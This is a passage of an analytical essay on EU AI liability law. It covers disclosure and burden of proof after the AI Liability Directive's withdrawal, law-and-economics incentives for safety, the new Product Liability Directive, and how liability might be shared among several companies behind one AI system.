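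The AI Liability Directive would have made compliance very valuable to providers of high-risk systems. A claimant who could not show one of the five listed breaches would have lost the presumption of causation. She could still have tried to prove carelessness under national law, but unless that law gave her more help, she would have had to prove how the carelessness affected the model's output. If the model was too opaque for her to do so, compliance would have protected the provider almost as a defence would.

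The directive's withdrawal left these questions to the member states. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a breach of the AI Act's safety duties can trigger a presumption of defect under the adopted product liability rules, but national law still governs fault-based claims. Courts in two member states may therefore weigh the same proof of conformity differently in a negligence claim.

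### Systems that are not high-risk

Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive limited disclosure to high-risk systems. The Commission argued that it would be disproportionate to expect operators of less risky systems to document them to a similar level. Botero Arcila replies that these systems can also be opaque and cause harm. Ranking systems by risk may be sensible when regulators decide what to supervise, but it does little to help a person injured by a system that regulators thought unlikely to cause injury. Hacker had already criticised the liability proposals for relying too heavily on the Act's risk categories, since the list of high-risk systems includes some that it should not and omits others that it should include.

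The meal-planning app that suggested a recipe for chlorine gas illustrates the gap. Such an app would probably not be high-risk. In a fault-based claim, a poisoned customer could have asked the court to presume causation under the directive if it was excessively difficult to prove. But she would first have had to prove fault, the main condition for the presumption, and she could not have used Article 3, the directive's usual means of getting the evidence.

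Product liability would have helped this customer, because she suffered a physical injury and Article 8 covered all products. Botero Arcila objects here that a court can't order a company to hand over records it never had to keep. The rule for technically complex cases reduces this problem, though the customer must still show that a defect was likely. De Boiscuille similarly concludes in *New product liability in the Age of AI* that the reformed directive is only partly adapted to how evidence works in the digital age. The gap is widest for people whose harm the product rules don't cover at all, such as someone who loses only money or suffers discrimination because of an unlisted system.

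Botero Arcila recommends giving courts the same power to order disclosure in fault-based claims as in product liability claims, whatever the system's risk category. Where documents are missing, she wants courts to be able to ask the developer or deployer to explain how the system operates, as far as possible, if the claimant justifies the request. This answers much of the Commission's objection about cost, since a company would have to explain its system only after someone had brought a plausible claim. But an explanation written during a lawsuit is weaker evidence than a log made before anyone was hurt, because the defendant has an interest in how the explanation reads and some models are difficult even for their developers to explain.

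Some of this advice still has support after the directive's withdrawal. In CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, Kai Zenner, who worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament, calls the withdrawal a mistake. He too wants AI companies to disclose potential evidence, and wants liability rules to help in cases of discrimination.

### Violations without provable damage

Better access to evidence doesn't help a claimant if the law doesn't recognise their harm as damage. The AI Liability Directive would have left the definition of damage to national law, except where EU law had already harmonised it. Botero Arcila illustrates this problem with *UI v. Österreichische Post*, a data protection case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in May 2023.

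The Austrian postal service used an algorithm to infer the political affinities of the population, and sold the resulting target groups to organisations for advertising. The postal service concluded that one man, who had not consented, had a high affinity with a certain party. He said this had caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. He asked for an injunction and €1,000.

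The GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from an infringement. The court held that a claimant must prove an infringement, damage and a causal link between them, so an infringement alone is not enough. It reasoned that the GDPR would not mention damage separately if every infringement counted as damage. It also noted that people can complain to a supervisory authority, and authorities can impose fines, even if no one has suffered damage.

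The judgment still allows claims for distress. The court said that damage must be understood broadly, and it rejected any minimum level of seriousness. But the claimant has to prove the distress, and the sums can be small. Botero Arcila mentions a 2014 case in which a person asked for more than €2 million and a Barcelona court ordered Google to pay €8,000, taking into account the anguish of having to get the data corrected or removed.

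Botero Arcila sees a paradox in the remedies for violations of fundamental rights. The laws that protect these rights offer remedies that don't require damage, such as an injunction or a declaration that someone acted unlawfully, but they lack the disclosure rules and presumptions that the Commission designed for opaque systems. The liability proposals had those rules and presumptions but required damage. This requirement also limits her larger thesis, because liability law can't supply what the AI Act lacks when a violation causes no loss that money can repair or that a court will recognise.

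Botero Arcila therefore suggests that legislators carry the tools of the AI Liability Directive into other laws that protect fundamental rights, including the directives against discrimination. Disclosure would be the more useful tool for the rejected applicant. EU anti-discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, but she will struggle to obtain those facts when the only trace of the discrimination is a score in someone else's software.

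## What liability adds to the incentives for safety, from the 2024 article to December 2026

Rules of proof determine who wins a claim after an injury, but they also affect what companies do beforehand, because a company that expects to lose lawsuits has a reason to prevent the injuries behind them. This is relevant to Botero Arcila's claim in the 2024 abstract that regulation alone may leave some parties with too little reason to take care.

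### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Law and economics treats an accident as a loss that somebody could have reduced by spending money, time or convenience on precautions. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Each further reduction in risk tends to cost more than the last, so the aim is not to prevent every accident. Economists therefore want the law to put liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, because that party will then weigh the cost of precautions against the harm they would prevent.

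Most of the economics in the 2023 draft comes from *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2022), by Buiten, de Streel and Peitz. They argue that AI moves control from the user to the producer. The owner of an ordinary car decides when and how to drive it and whether to repair it, so she can usually prevent accidents and buy insurance more cheaply than anyone else. The owner of a self-driving car chooses the destination, and the producer's software makes most of the other decisions. But the owner may still have to install updates or take the wheel, so perhaps no single party can avoid every accident at the lowest cost.

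Regulators have to write one set of requirements for a whole category of systems, often before they know how the systems will fail. A company usually knows more about its own product, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge even where no regulator has told it what to do.

### A precaution beyond the legal minimum

A numerical example shows when liability adds something to regulation. The figures are illustrative, not Botero Arcila's. A company sells an AI product that meets every legal requirement but is still expected to cause €5 million of harm. Extra testing would be worthwhile because it would cost €1 million and cut the expected harm to €2 million. The table shows what the company would do if every victim sued and recovered whatever the rule allowed.

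| Rule | Company's cost without testing | Company's cost with testing | Its choice | Harm left with the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation alone | €0 | €1 million | No testing | €5 million |
| Strict liability | €5 million | €3 million | Testing | €0 |
| Negligence, compliance counts as sufficient care | €0 | €1 million | No testing | €5 million |
| Negligence, compliance does not count as sufficient care | €3 million | €1 million | Testing | €2 million |

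Under regulation alone, the company gains nothing from the extra testing. Strict liability makes it pay for all the harm, so testing saves it €2 million overall. Negligence liability adds nothing to the company's incentives if courts always treat compliance as enough. Otherwise, a court can find the company careless for skipping a cheap and effective test, and make it pay for the €3 million of harm that the test would have prevented.

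Botero Arcila expects courts to rely partly on technical standards when they decide what care the law required. This creates a difficulty for her argument, because the more weight courts give those standards, the less reason a company has to exceed them.

The result also depends on whether victims can win their claims. If only one in four recovered compensation, testing would save the company €750,000 in payments, which is less than the testing costs. The company would test only if more than a third of the claims succeeded. Disclosure orders and presumptions help injured people win, so they can also determine whether a precaution saves the company more than it costs.

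Real companies have reasons besides liability to be careful, such as their reputation. In *When AI Fails*, Sanford (2026) describes how a single malfunction in the EU may lead to regulatory reporting, market surveillance and a contractual dispute as well as a civil claim.

Buiten and colleagues show that negligence and strict liability can in theory produce the same level of care, but that negligence requires the court to know much more. In their example, a system has a 5% chance of failing and causing €1 million of damage, when the best achievable balance of costs and risks would be a 1% chance. The company's fault accounts for four fifths of the risk, so a court applying negligence should award €800,000, while one applying strict liability would award the full €1 million. Buiten and colleagues prefer strict liability for rare failures that harm many people at once, because courts are unlikely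 to know either probability.

### Careless deployers and abandoned products

Strict liability also affects whether a company offers a product at all. In the example above, testing costs €1 million and the remaining harm is €2 million, so the product costs society €3 million even with testing. If it would earn the company €2.5 million and benefit nobody else, it is not worth having, and under strict liability the company would drop it. Under a negligence rule, the company would pay only for the tests, make a profit and leave the victims to bear the remaining harm.

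Now suppose the product also prevents €4 million of harm to other people, as a car might by braking for pedestrians whom a human driver would have hit. Society would be better off with the product, but under strict liability the company would still drop it, because the company pays for the harm the product causes and earns nothing for the harm it prevents. The 2023 draft uses this argument against applying strict liability to AI too broadly, and gives the example of diagnostic tools that detect disease better than doctors.

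Neither the draft nor Buiten and colleagues estimate how much useful AI this would deter. Buiten and colleagues note that liability may also encourage innovation, since it rewards companies for developing safer designs and makes customers more willing to trust them. They worry more about start-ups, which may go bankrupt after one large claim and leave victims without full compensation. Compulsory insurance would help the victims but weaken the company's incentive to reduce risk. Governments could subsidise valuable research directly rather than make accident victims pay for it.

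Botero Arcila also objects that strict liability for producers gives everyone else less reason to be careful. Buiten and colleagues make this point about victims, and Botero Arcila extends it to deployers. A hospital may spend less on training its staff to use a diagnostic tool if the manufacturer has to pay for every mistake.

The objection is fairly weak where the careless person is also the victim. A driver already has enough reason to avoid an injury such as a broken jaw, and courts can reduce her compensation if she was at fault. The objection is stronger for deployers, who put other people at risk. But the law can make the manufacturer strictly liable and still hold a deployer such as a hospital liable for negligence. Buiten and colleagues similarly want operators to bear some liability, because operators decide whether and where to use a system and benefit from it.

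Producers may also redesign or relabel their products to avoid liability. Buiten and colleagues expect that if the law were stricter for fully autonomous systems, producers would stop marketing their systems as autonomous and add long manuals on when the user must supervise. Botero Arcila has a similar worry about providers that add a human decision mainly for legal reasons.

### Rival views on liability and regulation

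One alternative is to rely mainly on liability and regulate much less in advance. Martin Kretschmer and colleagues recount in *The Risks of Risk-Based AI Regulation* (2023) that legislators since the 1990s have generally made providers of digital technology liable only after a breach of the law, and have kept advance restrictions for exceptional cases such as nuclear technology and human cloning. This approach spares makers of harmless products the cost of compliance, and regulators don't have to predict which systems will be dangerous.

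In the numerical example, strict liability would make the company test even without the AI Act. But this works only if victims discover the harm, can prove their claims and sue a company that can pay. The Dutch parents went six years without learning that the tax authority's system discriminated. Without a legal duty to keep records, a company could also make future claims harder by documenting less.

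Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, goes further and argues that liability alone can work against safety. Developers of the most advanced AI know more about its risks than anyone else, but fear of lawsuits may discourage them from investigating and disclosing those risks, because a worrying test result could be used as evidence against them. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate properly. This supports Botero Arcila's combination of regulation and liability, though it also suggests a drawback of the disclosure orders she favours. Companies must run any tests the law requires, but they may avoid voluntary ones if a court could later order them to hand over the results.

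In its October 2020 resolution, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with a list of those systems that legislators would review at least every six months. This would help victims, who would not have to prove fault or a defect. Buiten and colleagues object that the same technology can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another, and that lawsuits would turn into disputes over whether a device was AI and whether it was high-risk. They would rather add any stricter rules to existing laws for particular sectors, such as transport.

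There is also a case for waiting. Wendehorst, quoted in the 2023 draft, points out that member states already have sophisticated and long-standing liability rules, so the need for EU action is not obvious. National courts could adapt those rules as cases arise, and legislators would learn which problems are real. But people who can't get evidence often don't sue, so a lack of cases may itself be a sign of the problem. The Commission had also chosen to wait on whether the EU needed strict liability and compulsory insurance, and its proposed AI Liability Directive included a later review of that question.

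### The law in December 2026

That review will not take place. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, saying it foresaw no agreement on it. According to CEPA, companies had complained that the directive meant "more digital red tape". CEPA argues that a liability regime would have helped business by turning an uncertain exposure into a risk that companies and insurers could price.

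The withdrawal strengthens Botero Arcila's claim that the AI Act leaves a gap, but it removes most of what she hoped would fill it. If few claims against careless employers or hospitals succeed under national law, deployers have little financial reason to do more than the AI Act requires.

The new Product Liability Directive became law as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Two cars of the same model may therefore fall under different rules if the manufacturer put one on the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027, even if both crash in 2030.

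The adopted directive keeps most of the provisions Botero Arcila analysed but renumbers them. Disclosure of evidence is now in Article 9, the presumptions of defect and causation in Article 10, the defences in Article 11, and reductions for the victim's own fault in Article 13. Article 9 also allows a defendant to obtain evidence from the claimant. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

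For physical injuries, the directive does much of what she wanted, but it gives companies a weaker incentive for safety than the strict liability in the table. A court might decide that a product without the extra testing was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and then the company would owe nothing. De Boiscuille calls the directive an updated version of an old regime, with a wider scope but limited power to ensure compensation. A deployer that only uses a product is not liable under the directive.

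The third change is that the Digital Omnibus delays the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems until December 2027. The new product liability rules will therefore apply almost a year before those duties, although Botero Arcila had analysed the two together.

Suppose an AI system controlling a town's water supply fails in the spring of 2027 and makes a resident ill. She can ask a court to order disclosure, but the Act does not yet require the provider to have written the technical documentation or kept the logs. She also cannot rely on a breach of the Act's high-risk duties to have the court presume a defect, though she could still rely on a breach of other safety rules. The delay in these duties makes liability more important, because less regulation is in force, but also harder to use.

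### Several companies behind one system

So far the example has involved one company, but many AI systems involve several. In a 2025 report for Mozilla, Botero Arcila addresses this "problem of many hands", in which a victim can't tell which of several contributors caused the harm. According to Mozilla's summary (2025), Botero Arcila asks policymakers to choose a liability regime, decide how the companies should share liability, and then decide whether to correct the imbalance of information between companies and victims.

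Botero Arcila proposes fault-based liability as the baseline. Each company would share responsibility if shown to be at fault, and the law would help claimants show this by giving them access to evidence and easing or reversing the burden of proof. In some cases she would apply product liability or strict liability instead. She was already wary of making one party pay for everything in the 2023 draft.

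Buiten and colleagues provide an argument for this baseline, although they wrote before her report. In one of their examples, an accident would cause €1 million of damage. Its probability is 3% if two companies are both careful and 5% if either is careless, so care by both prevents €20,000 of expected harm. Self-driving cars are similar, because a good sensor helps little if the software fails.

To add some costs to their example, suppose care costs the software company €12,000 and the sensor maker €5,000. Together they should spend the €17,000. But if they split any compensation equally regardless of fault, the software company saves only €10,000 by being careful, which is less than its care costs, so it won't take care. The sensor maker then has no reason to be careful either, because its care alone doesn't reduce the risk. If a court can identify the careless company and make it pay at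 least for the extra risk it created, carelessness costs that company €20,000 or more, so both will take care.

The solution depends on courts being able to tell who was careless. According to the 2023 draft, the Principles of European Tort Law divide responsibility equally when nobody can estimate how likely each cause was, the rule that fails in this example. Buiten and colleagues suggest that any company that can't prove it was careful should pay in full. Good records would then protect a careful company as well as help the victim, which is another reason the delay to the AI Act's documentation duties matters.

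Botero Arcila addresses the division of responsibility more directly in an article for the *Journal of Tort Law*, published in its *Extended Reality Symposium* in 2025. She draws on existing tort doctrine about suppliers of raw materials and components. Botero Arcila proposes that courts consider:

- the relative expertise of the companies
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
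- the context in which the system is used
- whether a supplier should have foreseen the specific use and its risks
- how much each company contributed to the harmful outcome

A hiring tool illustrates how these factors might work. One company develops a general language model. A software company fine-tunes it to rank job applicants, using labelled CVs from a data supplier. The labels penalise career breaks, so the tool ranks many mothers too low. A retailer buys the tool and rejects everyone in the bottom half without reading their applications.

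The software company is the strongest candidate for liability. It knew what the tool was for, had the expertise to test it, and could have compared the scores of men and women before selling it. The data supplier should have foreseen the problem if it sold the labels specifically for recruitment, but it had much less control over the outcome if it labelled the CVs to the software company's instructions. The developer of the general model contributed little, unless it had advertised the model for ranking applicants.

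The retailer could have read the applications, though it had no way to inspect the model. It should bear more of the liability if it was instructed not to reject people automatically, and less if the software company sold the tool for automatic rejection.

The factors don't determine what percentage each company should pay, and two judges could reasonably weigh them differently. Nor do they give the applicant a claim where the law otherwise denies her one. If her only harm is discrimination, she can't use the new Product Liability Directive against the software company, even though that company could have prevented the harm most cheaply. She has a more practical claim against the retailer under anti-discrimination law. Whether the software company then has a reason to fix the tool depends largely on whether the retailer's contract lets it recover the money from the software company.
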